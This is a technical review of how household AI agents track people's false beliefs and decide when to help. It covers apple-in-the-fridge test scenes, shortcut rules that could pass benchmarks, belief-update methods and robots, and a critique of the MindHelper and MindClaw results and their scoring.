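The first two scenes are identical from the moment Alice comes back in, so an agent can respond differently to them only by using what she saw earlier. The last two keep her false belief about the apple but change what she wants. In both, bringing her the apple would still be a mistake.

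The rule fails the plant-watering scene only if it treats watering as searching. A model could easily make this error if it learned what searching looks like from scenes such as MindPower's own apple scene, where Alice searches just by walking around. If she sat down with a book instead of watering the plants, the rule would not fire and would pass by luck. The fourth scene therefore needs some movement. MindHelper, the later live test, also has scenes in which the agent should stay silent.

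The true-belief scene is the hardest to get right. People sometimes walk to the table for an apple they watched someone put away, out of habit or inattention, so an agent that offers it is acting reasonably. The caterpillar experiment partly avoided this problem by giving the man something visible to struggle with. The kitchen version could do the same by replacing the table with a cupboard that has a stiff door. If Alice left the apple in the cupboard, saw David take it out, and now tugs at the door, the helpful act is to open the door. If she missed the move, the helpful act is to tell her about it or go to the fridge. Both scenes then require the agent to do something, whereas in the table version an agent that never moves might get credit for restraint. It would help to show the scenes to people first and keep only those where they agree about what Alice wants.

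#### Shortcuts that survive

The belief-blind rule would score 100% on a benchmark made up only of false-belief scenes. It scores 25% when the four scenes appear equally often, and zero when an agent must pass all four versions of a story to earn the point. An agent that always does nothing also scores zero under that requirement, because the first scene requires help.

A slightly better rule is to fetch the apple whenever someone who missed the move seems to be searching. An agent that follows this rule passes the false-belief and true-belief scenes but fails the other two, because it also brings an apple to the woman with the carrot and the woman with the watering can. To pass all four, an agent has to combine what Alice saw with what she wants now.

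An agent could still notice that Alice missed the move and is looking for the apple, and bring it to her, without registering that she thinks it is *on the table*. Barone and colleagues looked for this shortcut with their ignorant bear. Adding a scene in which Alice never knew where the apple was would not expose it, because she would need to be told then too. The content of her belief matters only when the agent has to predict where she will go. Suppose the agent has to leave the house before Alice gets back and can only leave her a note. The note belongs where she left the apple, whether that was the table or the windowsill, even though the apple is now in the fridge in both cases. An agent that knows only that she missed the move has no way to choose between the two places.

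Priewasser's third box also has a kitchen counterpart. Alice misses the move, then comes back and searches a drawer where the apple has never been. An agent that brings her the apple is probably relying on her earlier interest in it. But that response would be hard to call wrong after the exchange with Jacob, so the scene is better for diagnosing how an agent decides than for scoring the agent.

### What the prompt gives away

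Control scenes would not be enough if the instructions gave away the answer. MindPower's test prompt includes a solved example about a mug, and a model can copy the example's belief layer by filling in three blanks: the object that moved, the first place it was put and the last. The result reads like an attribution of belief, and it will be correct in any scene where the person missed a single move.

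The belief the model writes down is open to the same doubt as its action. In the true-belief version of the apple scene, filling in the same three blanks produces "Alice thinks the apple is on the table", which is false because she watched David put it in the fridge. Only a scene like this can show whether the model used what she saw. The sample perfume story is an accidental example, since Mark was the last to move the bottle.

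Every answer must also express a wish to help and include an action, so a model has no valid way to answer that it should leave Alice alone with her plants. If it brings her the apple, it may have misread the scene or may just be following instructions. The grading is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o score how well the layers of an answer fit together, and tell it to mark an answer incorrect if it merely asks whether the person needs help. But asking may well be the best the agent can do when Alice knows where the apple is and is looking at the table for some other reason.

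None of this is hard to fix. An experimenter could drop the solved example, or add a second in which David watched Mia load the dishwasher and is now looking for something else. The prompt could also allow an empty list of actions. Running each model with and without examples would show how much its success depends on them. Zhang and colleagues instead compare three prompts on GPT-4o: the six-layer format, a direct answer, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The first two contain the mug example, but the third, as printed, contains no example. Any difference between six-layer and ordinary reasoning could therefore come partly from the missing example.

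A model can also learn the pattern from its training scenes. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on a random four-fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest, so scenes from the same templates presumably ended up in both sets. If the person who comes back is nearly always mistaken, training does little to teach a model to check whether that person saw the move.

### Stories with one detail changed

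Michal Kosinski, a psychologist, reported that GPT-3.5 could solve standard written false-belief stories. In reply, Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) changed one detail of the stories at a time. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she thought it was chocolate. In another story, one man puts a cat in a basket, and a second man moves it to a box while the first is away. When Ullman asked where the second man thought the cat was, the model chose the basket, although he had moved the cat himself.

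Both changes turn a false-belief story into a true-belief one but keep most of the words. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned how such stories usually end. Ullman argued that in this area, a few revealing failures should outweigh a high average score.

Kosinski's published paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three true-belief versions and reversed copies of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. Ullman's results are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do with a written story. His method is still useful and would need little change for household scenes, which could keep the apple, the fridge and the search but let Alice see David open the door.

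## How an agent can keep track of what a person believes

An agent needs a belief record to use what Alice saw before she left the kitchen. This record stores where each person thinks each object is, and it is separate from the agent's own record of where things are. The household agent MindClaw uses a belief table, and the robot in a Manchester experiment on how people react to correction used a Bayesian network, which stores probabilities. Whatever the format, the agent has to decide when to change an entry.

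### The update rule

The basic rule is the one that UserHarness applies to written stories: a person's entry changes when they see or hear about a change, and otherwise stays as it was. Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialToM*, give VLMs almost exactly this instruction in a test of what another character in a simulated home can see and know. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, call the second half of the rule the "Principle of Inertia". In the apple scene, it works like this:

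| Step | Event | What Alice learns | Agent's own record | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice puts the apple on the table | The apple is on the table | Table | Table |
| 2 | Alice goes out | Nothing | Table | Table |
| 3 | David puts the apple in the fridge | Nothing | Fridge | Table |
| 4 | David leaves | Nothing | Fridge | Table |
| 5 | Alice walks in but can't see the tabletop yet | Nothing | Fridge | Table |
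| 6 | Alice looks at the table | The apple isn't there | Fridge | Unknown |
| 7 | The agent tells her where it is | The apple is in the fridge | Fridge | Fridge |

The agent finds a false belief by comparing the last two columns, which first differ at step 3. If Alice had watched David move the apple before she went out, the two entries would have changed together and she would have no false belief to correct.

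The rule needs an addition for step 6, where Alice sees that the object is missing. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), which tests language models on household stories, states this addition in its prompt. If someone checks the place where they thought an object was and doesn't find it, their entry for that object becomes unknown, unless they have learned of another place. The check has to be complete, so a glance at a cluttered table might not be enough.

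The same prompt covers messages. Even a false message changes the recipient's belief. If a message conflicts with what the recipient sees during the same exchange, they go by what they see, but a later message can replace an older belief. For example, if David texts Alice that he put the apple in the fridge, her entry should change even though she didn't see him do it. An agent that misses the text will interrupt her to tell her something she already knows.

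Identical objects cause a different problem. Suppose there is one apple on the table and another just like it on the counter, and David moves the one from the table to the fridge. Yin and colleagues distinguish four cases, which in the kitchen would be:

| Did Alice see David pick it up? | What she saw next | Where she thinks the apple from the table is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | David putting it in the fridge | In the fridge |
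| Yes | Nothing | Not on the table, location unknown |
| No | David putting an apple in the fridge | Uncertain, since it could be either apple |
| No | Nothing | On the table |

A record that always holds one definite location per object gets the two middle cases wrong.

### A robot that tracks who is in the room

Dissing and Bolander's *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a 2009 robot by Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues that kept a separate set of beliefs for each person. The robot added an observation to a person's set only if it judged that the person could see the event.

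In 2020, Dissing and Bolander replaced the separate sets with dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for working out how events change what people believe, including what they believe about each other. In this logic, a person believes something if it is true in every state of affairs that the person considers possible (each called a "possible world"). The researchers' humanoid robot, Pepper, watched people move coloured cubes between lidded boxes, but the logic updates beliefs about an apple in the same way.

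Just before David moves the apple, there is one possible world, with the apple on the table. The robot represents the move as:

David: {−In(apple, table), +In(apple, fridge)}

This means that David makes "the apple is on the table" false and "the apple is in the fridge" true. The robot then updates its model as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the world. In the old copy, the apple is still on the table. In the new copy, which is now the actual world, the apple is in the fridge.
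2. It links everyone who saw the move to the new copy, as the only world they consider possible.
3. It links everyone who missed the move to the old copy, where everyone else also thinks the apple is on the table.

With B for "believes that", the result is:

B_David In(apple, fridge)
B_Alice In(apple, table)
B_Alice B_David In(apple, table)

The last line is what psychologists call a second-order belief. The robot can compute beliefs of any order, which was the main attraction of the logic.

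Fifty people who didn't know the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs. The robot identified the false belief in every run, but in most runs someone had to repeat an action the robot had missed, usually because a cube had moved too fast for the camera. The cubes carried printed markers to help the robot recognise them, and the robot used two extra cameras on tripods. It also assumed that everyone in the room saw everything that happened there. The experiment therefore shows that the robot's logic gives the right answer when its perception is correct, but its perception often failed even in this simple setting.

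The robot could also offer help. If a person said which cube they had come for, it announced the cube's location only if they didn't already believe the cube was there. If a person *i* silently reached for a box *b*, it searched for any cube *x* that met this condition:

¬In(x, b) ∧ B_i In(x, b)

The cube was not in box 1, but the person believed it was. The robot then told the person where the cube was. The robot used the content of the belief, not just the fact that the person had missed something, because it treated a hand near box 1 as a sign that the person wanted something they expected to find there.

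Dissing and Bolander assume the robot is never wrong. They also say the standard form of the logic cannot model people recovering from false beliefs, which rules out steps 6 and 7 of the apple scene. The robot can tell Alice where the apple is, but it would need a richer logic to record that she now knows.

### Combining several cameras

Yuan and colleagues worked with ordinary video, without markers. Their system builds graphs of where people and objects are, one for each camera and a joint one that combines them, along with a graph of what each person believes. It looks for the set of graphs, PG, that best explains the video, I:

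PG* = argmax p(I | PG) · p(PG)

The first term is higher when the graphs fit what the cameras recorded. The second is higher when the graphs are consistent, for example when a cup moves at a plausible speed and has the same colour from every angle.

A person's belief graph contains the objects in the area as they were when the robot last observed that person there. This is less precise than tracking what the person looked at, because it assumes that even someone with their back turned saw everything in the area.

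The main test had eight scenes, each filmed by four cameras, in which three people moved 12 to 16 cups around. The system correctly answered 81% of 200 questions about where someone thought a cup was. Choosing at random among cups of the right colour and material gave 39%. Some of the errors presumably came from losing track of the cups. In a separate tracking test, the system located 98% of the cups that nobody had touched but only 82% of the cups that people had handled three times.

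A smaller set of single-camera videos included a helping question with a true-belief control, similar to the one in the caterpillar experiment. Someone empties a milk box, and another person later reaches for it. If that person didn't see the box being emptied, the right response is to hand them a different box that still has milk. If they did see it, the right response is to hand them the empty box, presumably so they can throw it away. The system answered 93% of false-belief questions and 94% of true-belief questions correctly. Those figures combine the helping questions with questions about where a person thinks something is, so the success rate for helping alone is unknown.

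### Estimating what a person saw from where they walked

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, estimate what a person could see from their position, the direction they faced and the route they took. Their robot has a camera with a depth sensor and knows its own location. It starts with a map of the objects in the house, which also serves as its first estimate of what the person believes. Someone has to notify it when an object enters or leaves the house. From then on, the system repeats these steps:

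1. It updates the robot's own map. An object detector finds objects in the image, and the depth sensor gives their positions. For each class of object, such as mugs, the system matches the ones in view to the ones on the map so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and then moves the entries.
2. It estimates the person's gaze from the direction that their hips and shoulders face, because head direction is unreliable from across a room.
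3. It fills in the person's route. If the robot lost sight of the person, a standard route-finding algorithm called A* finds a path between the last two sightings.
4. It works out what was visible. At each point on the route, it takes the objects on the robot's map that fall within the person's field of view and removes any that are behind a wall.
5. It updates the person's map with the remaining objects, using the same matching procedure as for the robot's map.

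An object that the person couldn't have seen keeps its old place on the person's map, as the update rule requires.

The system would track Alice's belief incorrectly in the apple scene for two reasons. It treats only walls as blocking a person's view, so once Alice faced the closed fridge, it would record that she had seen the apple inside, erasing her false belief from the record while she still held it. The published algorithm also updates a map only from objects that come into view, so it has no step for recording that an object is missing. Even after Alice looked at the empty table, her entry for the apple would still be "table".

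#### Measuring the distance between two maps

Kolb and colleagues compare maps with a measure they call SMCC, for "Summed Minimum Cost by Class":

SMCC(A, B) = Σ_{c ∈ C} minCost(A_c, B_c)

A and B are the two maps, C is the set of object classes, and A_c and B_c are the positions of the objects of class *c* on each map. The minimum cost is the shortest total distance the objects in one set would have to move to match the positions in the other. Kolb and colleagues add up these distances for all classes and divide by the number of objects, which gives an average error in metres.

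Suppose two maps of a kitchen agree on the positions of nine objects but differ by 3 metres on the position of a tenth, the apple. SMCC is 3 metres, and the average error is 0.3 metres. The average would be the same if all ten objects were off by 0.3 metres, which would hardly matter to anyone looking for them. A low average can therefore hide a mistake that a helper should correct. Swapping two mugs doesn't change SMCC, because objects of the same class count as interchangeable. If Alice cares which mug is hers, it needs its own class.

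#### "Parents are Out!"

The main test takes place in VirtualHome, the simulator also used for many of the MindPower scenes. A person leaves a tidy house, and most of the objects are moved while they are away. The person then returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute, with the robot following. The robot's estimate of the person's map differed from the person's actual map by an average of 0.356 metres per object.

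Kolb and colleagues attribute more than a third of the error in the main test to the simulator, which doesn't report exactly where its characters' cameras point. Even when nothing in the house had moved, the error was just under 0.25 metres.

They also replaced parts of the system with perfect information from the simulator to see which parts caused the errors. This barely changed the error, which stayed between 0.344 and 0.378 metres across ten combinations and was 0.360 with perfect object detection, body pose and route. Dropping the route estimate gave an error of 0.345, slightly lower than keeping it. The robot was following the person, so there were probably few gaps in the route to fill. The route estimate would matter more for a robot that stays in the kitchen while people come and go.

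The biggest limitation is that the person was simulated too. This person perceived everything in view perfectly and updated their map in the same way as the robot. The 0.356 metres is therefore the difference between two runs of much the same procedure on different inputs, and nobody measured what any human believed. Real people overlook things in plain sight and forget where they put them. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has collected data on what people in a realistic home or workplace know about the objects around them. They suggest estimating the probability that a person saw an object, based on how long it was in view and at what angle, instead of making a yes-or-no judgment.

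#### Choosing which objects to mention

After a party, the robot might find that a person has dozens of false beliefs about where objects are. Listing them all would be tiresome, so Kolb and colleagues had the robot narrow them down in two steps. It first lists the objects that are more than a set distance from every place where the person thinks there is an object of the same class. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then picks the ones relevant to what the person wants to do, such as making a sandwich or doing laundry.

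| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, whole list at once, with reasoning | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Language model, one object at a time, with reasoning | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Language model, one object at a time, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Small text classifier | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of the chosen objects that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant objects that the method chose. Kolb and colleagues prefer the one-at-a-time prompt with reasoning because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones, though they didn't ask people about this. With that prompt, the robot would miss about six in ten of the relevant objects, and the person would have to find those without help.

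All the results come from one run of the party scenario and nine activities. Kolb and colleagues judged relevance against their own list of which objects go with which activity, so the scores measure how well a method picks out useful objects, not whether the person was mistaken about them. The robot was also given the activity, whereas an agent watching Alice would have to infer what she wants.

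Kolb and colleagues ran the same code on a real robot, a Stretch RE2. They report that the robot could maintain its map (with "substantial hardware limitations"), recognise a person and estimate their beliefs, but they give no error figures.

### How well VLMs judge what a person can see

Kolb and colleagues calculate visibility from geometry, but a VLM that receives only video has to judge it from the images. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that psychologists distinguish two levels of the ability to judge what another person sees. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them, for instance that a 6 on the floor looks like a 9 from the other side.

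To correct a false belief, an agent mainly needs Level 1 perspective-taking. It has to know whether Alice could see David move the apple, but not how the apple looked from where she stood. Level 2 matters if the agent gives directions, because "on the left" means something different to a person facing the other way.

A model can be good at judging whether someone sees an object but poor at judging how it looks to them. In tests by Prunty and colleagues, the older model o4-mini was right 81–99% of the time about whether a figure could see a symbol, depending on the viewing angle, but only 28–57% of the time about what the symbol looked like to the figure. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 103 openly available models what a toy monkey on the far side of a card would see. The models averaged 9%, when guessing would give 25%, and about three-quarters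 of the answers repeated the camera's view. The answer key turns the text upside down, as if the card lay flat between the camera and the monkey, which doesn't match the paper's description of the card as upright. Whether or not the key is right, low scores on tests of how things look to someone else are weak evidence of whether a model can tell that Alice missed the move.

Newer models do well on Level 1 when the scene is simple. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, showed models a table with three or four numbered blocks and a partition that hid one of them from a figure on the far side. Six GPT models were right in 88–97% of replies when listing the blocks the figure could see, and the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B was right in 96%.

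Furnished rooms are much harder. Yin and colleagues tested four models in VirtualHome, including Qwen3.8-27B, which fell to 59% on a similar question:

| Question | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these objects can the person see? | 82% | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| Which object could the person not see at any of these moments? | 63% | 57% | 43% | 41% |
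| Which picture shows what the person sees? (Level 2) | 65% | 53% | 42% | 36% |
| Where does the person think the object is, after a move they may have missed? | 43% | 23% | 20% | 10% |

Guessing would give 25% on the first three questions and 20% on the last. People averaged 94% across all the tasks in a small pilot, though the participants had helped write the test.

In the usual apple scene, the visibility judgment is easier than any of these because Alice is in another room. A harder version would keep her in the kitchen with her back turned while David moves the apple. Yin and colleagues include episodes like this, in which the model has to predict which way a person will turn to find an object that moved behind their back. They don't report a separate score for these episodes.

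Poor vision accounts for much of the difficulty. On a sample of 20 questions per task, Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with text records of where everything was and what everyone did. GPT-6 Astra's score on which object a person can see rose from 75% to 95%, but its score on where a person thinks a moved object is rose from 25% to only 45%. In nine of the 14 questions where the person could not tell which of two similar objects had moved, the model still gave a definite location. A short program could apply the four-case table to the same records without making that mistake, so it may be better to use a VLM to recognise events and ordinary code to track beliefs.

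Having the model write the record itself gives mixed results. When Yin and colleagues told the models to keep running notes on what each character knew, Gemini 4 Argon's score on the moved-object question rose from 43% to 71%, but GPT-6 Astra's didn't improve. Storing the notes as a structured graph lowered all four models' scores on judging what an obstacle hides from the person. If a model wrote down a wrong judgment about what someone could see, the error could persist through later updates.

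Writing down what a person sees can also change what a model does next. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the figure asked the model to move "the largest block", which was hidden from the figure by the partition. The six GPT models chose that block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when the prompt first asked which blocks the figure could see, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. Guo and colleagues then retested three of the models with an added sentence saying that the figure didn't know about the hidden blocks and didn't mean them, and the effect nearly disappeared. GPT-6 Astra, which they tested only with the visibility question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

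## Deciding when to step in

An agent with a belief record can tell that Alice is wrong about where the apple is as soon as David shuts it in the fridge. The agent could tell her when she walks in, when she heads for the table, or when she finds the table empty. It could also say nothing, since she may not want the apple. MindPower always requires an action, so it leaves out this last option. MindHelper, the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, focuses mainly on whether the agent steps in at the right time and holds back when it should.

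### Running the scene live

MindHelper has the same two kinds of task as MindPower and uses the same two simulators, but the agent stays connected to the simulator while the scene plays. It receives the scene in short stretches called windows. Zhang and colleagues write the window at time t as:

wₜ = O(eₜ, hₜ)

Here eₜ is the state of the home, including where each object is, hₜ is what the person is visibly doing, and O is the process of observation. After each window, the agent outputs either an action or "none". The simulator then works out what happens next:

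(eₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = T(eₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

The agent outputs aₜ, and T covers both how aₜ changes the home and what the person does next. If the agent opens the fridge, the next window shows it open, and the agent has to continue from that state.

The agent should help only when a false belief or an unstated goal stops the person from getting on with a task. In Zhang and colleagues' example, David comes back for the apple. The agent should output "none" while he is away and when he returns, even though he is already mistaken by then. Once his mistake prevents him from finding the apple, the agent should take it out of the fridge and give it to him. It should do only what the person needs, such as fetching the object or completing the one step they can't manage.

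### Waiting until the person is stuck

Most false beliefs about an object's location are harmless, and the agent often can't tell which ones matter until the person starts looking. Waiting also makes the test easier to label, because annotators can probably agree more easily on when someone is stuck than on when that person would have welcomed a warning.

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes a similar rule, under which a robot corrects a person's belief only if the error is relevant to their joint task. The robot can stay quiet even when the person's plan wouldn't work, if it predicts that they will see the facts for themselves. If David had moved the apple from the table to the counter beside it, Alice would see it as she arrived, so the robot needn't speak. If the apple is in the fridge, she will see only that it has gone from the table,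 so the robot should tell her where it is. The rule depends on whether her plan *will* fail, so a robot can apply it before she has tried.

Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, go further and argue that a robot should anticipate false beliefs that would harm the task. There are good reasons to want this in a home. Suppose David has moved Alice's stool and she is about to sit down. If the agent waits until her false belief gets in her way, she will already have fallen. Or suppose he has swapped two similar medicine bottles on a shelf, and Alice takes the one on the left as usual and swallows the wrong pill. Her false belief never stopped her from carrying on with her task, so an agent following MindHelper's rule would not have spoken.

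For an ordinary object, the choice depends on how likely the person is to want it and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that Alice is going for the apple, S the cost to her of a fruitless search, and I the cost of a remark she didn't need. Speaking early is worthwhile if:

p · S > (1 − p) · I, or equivalently p > I / (I + S)

If a fruitless search would waste 20 seconds and a needless remark would waste 5, the agent should speak once it is more than 20% sure. If the search would take only 2 seconds because the apple is in plain view, the agent should wait until it is about 71% sure. For the stool, the threshold is close to zero. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary by person. For example, a fruitless trip to another room may be much harder for a wheelchair user than for someone else. MindHelper's rule amounts to a threshold near 100% in every scene.

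An agent can also become confident sooner by learning a person's routine. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, had a VLM watch a person's morning at a desk, during which the robot had six chances to help. In one, the robot should bring the cereal when the person sits down with an empty bowl, before they get up to fetch it. At the end of each day, the system revised its written notes on the routine.

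Systems without such notes mostly chose not to act. With the notes, the system took an average of about 5 seconds to propose the right help on the first day and about 1 second on the fifth, but it also proposed help more often when the person needed none. None of these tasks involved a false belief, but an agent that knew Alice always eats an apple at four o'clock could reasonably tell her about the fridge as she came through the door.

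Waiting also makes MindHelper a weaker test of belief tracking. An agent that ignores beliefs and fetches whatever moved last once someone starts searching should do well on the false-belief scenes. To warn Alice before she reached the table, an agent would have to know that she had not seen the object move.

### Why doing nothing scores 50

Zhang and colleagues score timing with two percentages. The precise intervention rate measures how often the agent steps in when the person needs help. The precise silence rate measures how often it outputs "none" when the person doesn't. They then average the two:

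average = (intervention rate + silence rate) / 2

An agent that never acts has an intervention rate of 0 and a silence rate of 100, so it averages 50. If any action counted as stepping in, an agent that always acted would also average 50, and so would one that decided by tossing a coin. A score of 50 therefore means the agent can't tell when someone needs help.

The average is still better than a plain count of correct decisions. If silence is correct in 39 out of 40 windows, an agent that never acts is right 97.5% of the time.

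A measure called F1 penalises inactivity more clearly. It combines precision and recall, applied here to the agent's interventions:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that never intervenes has an F1 of zero, because it has no correct interventions. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 alongside the number of unwarranted responses per minute. In one of its tests, the Dispider system made only 0.05 unwarranted responses per minute, the fewest of any system, but its F1 was 1.09% because it almost always stayed silent when it should have responded.

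### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues ran ten models without added memory or planning software. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The eight open models were Qwen3-VL in three sizes, VideoLLaMA3-7B, InternVL3.5-8B, Video-R1, OneThinker and VideoAuto-R1.

None of these models had an intervention rate above 12.05%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was zero. OneThinker stayed silent throughout every episode, which makes it equivalent to the agent that never acts, with an average of 50. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed silent throughout 98.86% of its episodes.

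An earlier version of the paper reports more detail on what happened when models did act. Instead of the two rates, it uses a single intervention score for acting only when the person needs help. It also reports task accuracy, which measures whether the model understands what the person needs and the mental state behind it, and a score for whether the model's actions achieved their purpose. The last row is MindClaw, a system Zhang and colleagues built for the task.

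| System | Task accuracy | Intervention score (earlier version) | Actions that achieved their purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 8.70% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 15.60% | 76.10% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.50% | 19.30% | 22.20% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 11.40% | 8.10% |
| Video-R1 | 0% | 6.80% | 68.80% |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 0% | 3.50% | 33.30% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 1.10% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 0.90% | 0% |
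| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | No actions |
| OneThinker | 0% | 0% | No actions |
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 36.63% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 rarely acted at the right time, but when it did, its actions were good. VideoLLaMA3 had the highest intervention score of the ten models but mostly did the wrong thing. Ranking the models on timing alone would put VideoLLaMA3 above GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 would be the better helper.

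The silence doesn't show that these models lack theory of mind. The evidence in the apple scene is spread over several windows, and a model given only the current one can't detect that David moved the apple earlier. Its input would show a woman looking at a table, so "none" would be a sensible answer.

### MindClaw

MindClaw supplies the missing memory with a belief table that holds the agent's own record and each person's. A component called the trigger decides whether to add or change an entry in the table, call a reasoning module, call an action module, or do nothing.

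In the apple scene, this should work as follows:

| Event | What the trigger chooses | Belief table afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the apple on the table | Record where the apple is, then what Alice believes | Apple: table. Alice: table |
| Alice goes out | Nothing | No change |
| David puts the apple in the fridge | Update where the apple is, then record what David believes | Apple: fridge. Alice: table. David: fridge |
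| Alice walks back in | Nothing, or reasoning, which should conclude that she isn't stuck | No change |
| Alice looks around the table in vain | Reasoning, then action | No change until she has the apple or learns where it is |

The reasoning module judges whether Alice has a false belief, whether that belief is delaying her, and whether help is justified. A separate action module turns this judgment into commands for the robot, or into "none". This split makes failures easier to trace, because a wrong table entry, a trigger that never started the reasoning module, and a bad plan each leave a different record.

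The belief table has no obvious way to record that Alice has stopped believing the apple is on the kitchen table. The trigger can create and update entries, but it must pick each location from a list of valid ones. Unless "unknown" is on that list, her entry will still be "table" after she has seen that the kitchen table is empty. This does little harm if the agent is about to hand her the apple, but it could cause trouble if she gives up and makes toast instead, because the record would still show a false belief that she no longer has.

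#### How the trigger learns

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model pairs of successful and failed runs and asked it to summarise how they differed. The summaries became rules for decisions such as when to create a belief entry and when to do nothing. The system applies the strictest rules automatically and leaves the other cases to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, whose prompt contains the remaining rules.

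The earlier version of the paper includes a test of the trigger alone:

| Trigger | All decisions correct | Decisions correct, leaving out "do nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.51% | 9.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.63% | 26.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.57% | 20.32% |
| Qwen3-4B with rules | 77.71% | 41.61% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra training | 85.19% | 48.41% |
| Qwen3-4B with both (best version) | 89.71% | 64.14% |

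The problem with inactivity also arises here. If the last column covers the decisions where the right choice was something other than "do nothing", the best trigger's two figures can both be correct only if "do nothing" was right at least 71% of the time. A trigger that always did nothing would then have scored higher across all decisions than both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column is more informative, and it shows a real gain from the rules.

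It is less clear how well the rules would work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues checked them against the full set of runs. If that set included the runs used for scoring, the trigger had an advantage it wouldn't have in a new home.

#### Scores and ablations

MindClaw's task accuracy is 14.36%, compared with 3.80% for GPT-5.4, the best of the models run directly. Its intervention rate is 35.71% and its silence rate is 99.90%, for an average of 67.8%. It is therefore much better than an agent that never acts, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the occasions when someone needs help.

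The comparison with GPT-5.4 doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from MindClaw's design. In the earlier version, MindClaw uses GPT-5.5 to describe the scene, reason and choose actions, and the results table has no row for GPT-5.5 alone, so some of the improvement could come from the newer model. MindClaw can also use the simulator's scene data in addition to images, which would be a further advantage if the other models had only images.

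An ablation gives more direct evidence for the belief table. When Zhang and colleagues removed the table and tested the rest of the system, MindClaw's task accuracy fell to zero. In the earlier version, they measured the effect on the trigger's decisions instead. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 9.51% to 1.64%, but GPT-5.5's fell only from 20.32% to 18.75%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 could recover much of what it needed from the list of recent operations.

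These results show that the system needs a memory, but not that it needs a record of what *people believe*, because removing the table also deletes the actual location of every object. An agent that has lost the apple's location can't fetch it, whatever it knows about Alice. A better ablation would delete only the entries about people and keep those about objects. If task accuracy barely changed, the episodes would be solvable without tracking beliefs.

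### Figures that don't match

Zhang and colleagues give MindClaw's intervention rate as 36.63% in the abstract and 35.71% in the results table. The higher figure is probably left over from the earlier version, where it was the intervention score. That version called this score "PIA". PIA is now the average of the two rates, which should be 67.8, but the text still includes "36.63% PIA".

The printed average for Video-R1 is also wrong, because its two rates average about 55.66. A silence rate can't exceed 100%, so the model's intervention rate must be at least 11.3%, which is among the highest of the ten models.

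Gemini 3.1 Pro has a task accuracy of 2.25% but an intervention rate of zero. Both figures can be correct only if a model can earn task accuracy without stepping in at the right time, for instance by identifying the right object too early. Its task accuracy is the same in both versions of the paper, but its intervention figure went from 15.60% to zero. The new rate evidently measures something different from the old score, unless the models' outputs changed. In both versions, models run directly seldom help at the right time, but small differences between the models deserve little weight.

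Zhang and colleagues must have calculated the silence rates over units smaller than an episode, probably windows, though they don't state this and it is inferred from the arithmetic. Some rates are as precise as 99.96%, or about one error in 2,500. MindHelper has only a few hundred episodes, and even with 590, the number of scenes in MindPower, a single error would lower the rate to 99.83%. Dividing the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) used per episode by the tokens used per call gives about 37 to 43 calls an episode for the models run directly, which would mean more than 10,000 windows in total.

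If it is right, needless interruptions barely lower the silence rate. An agent that interrupted someone needlessly once in every 40-window episode would still score about 97.5%. The person would notice an interruption in every episode, but the average would drop by little more than a point. The share of episodes with at least one needless interruption would be a more useful measure to report.

### Newer models on related tests

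The newest models that Zhang and colleagues ran directly on MindHelper are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are now several releases old. Later systems have been run on other tests of when to step in. Those tests weren't designed around false beliefs, so their results are evidence only about timing and restraint.

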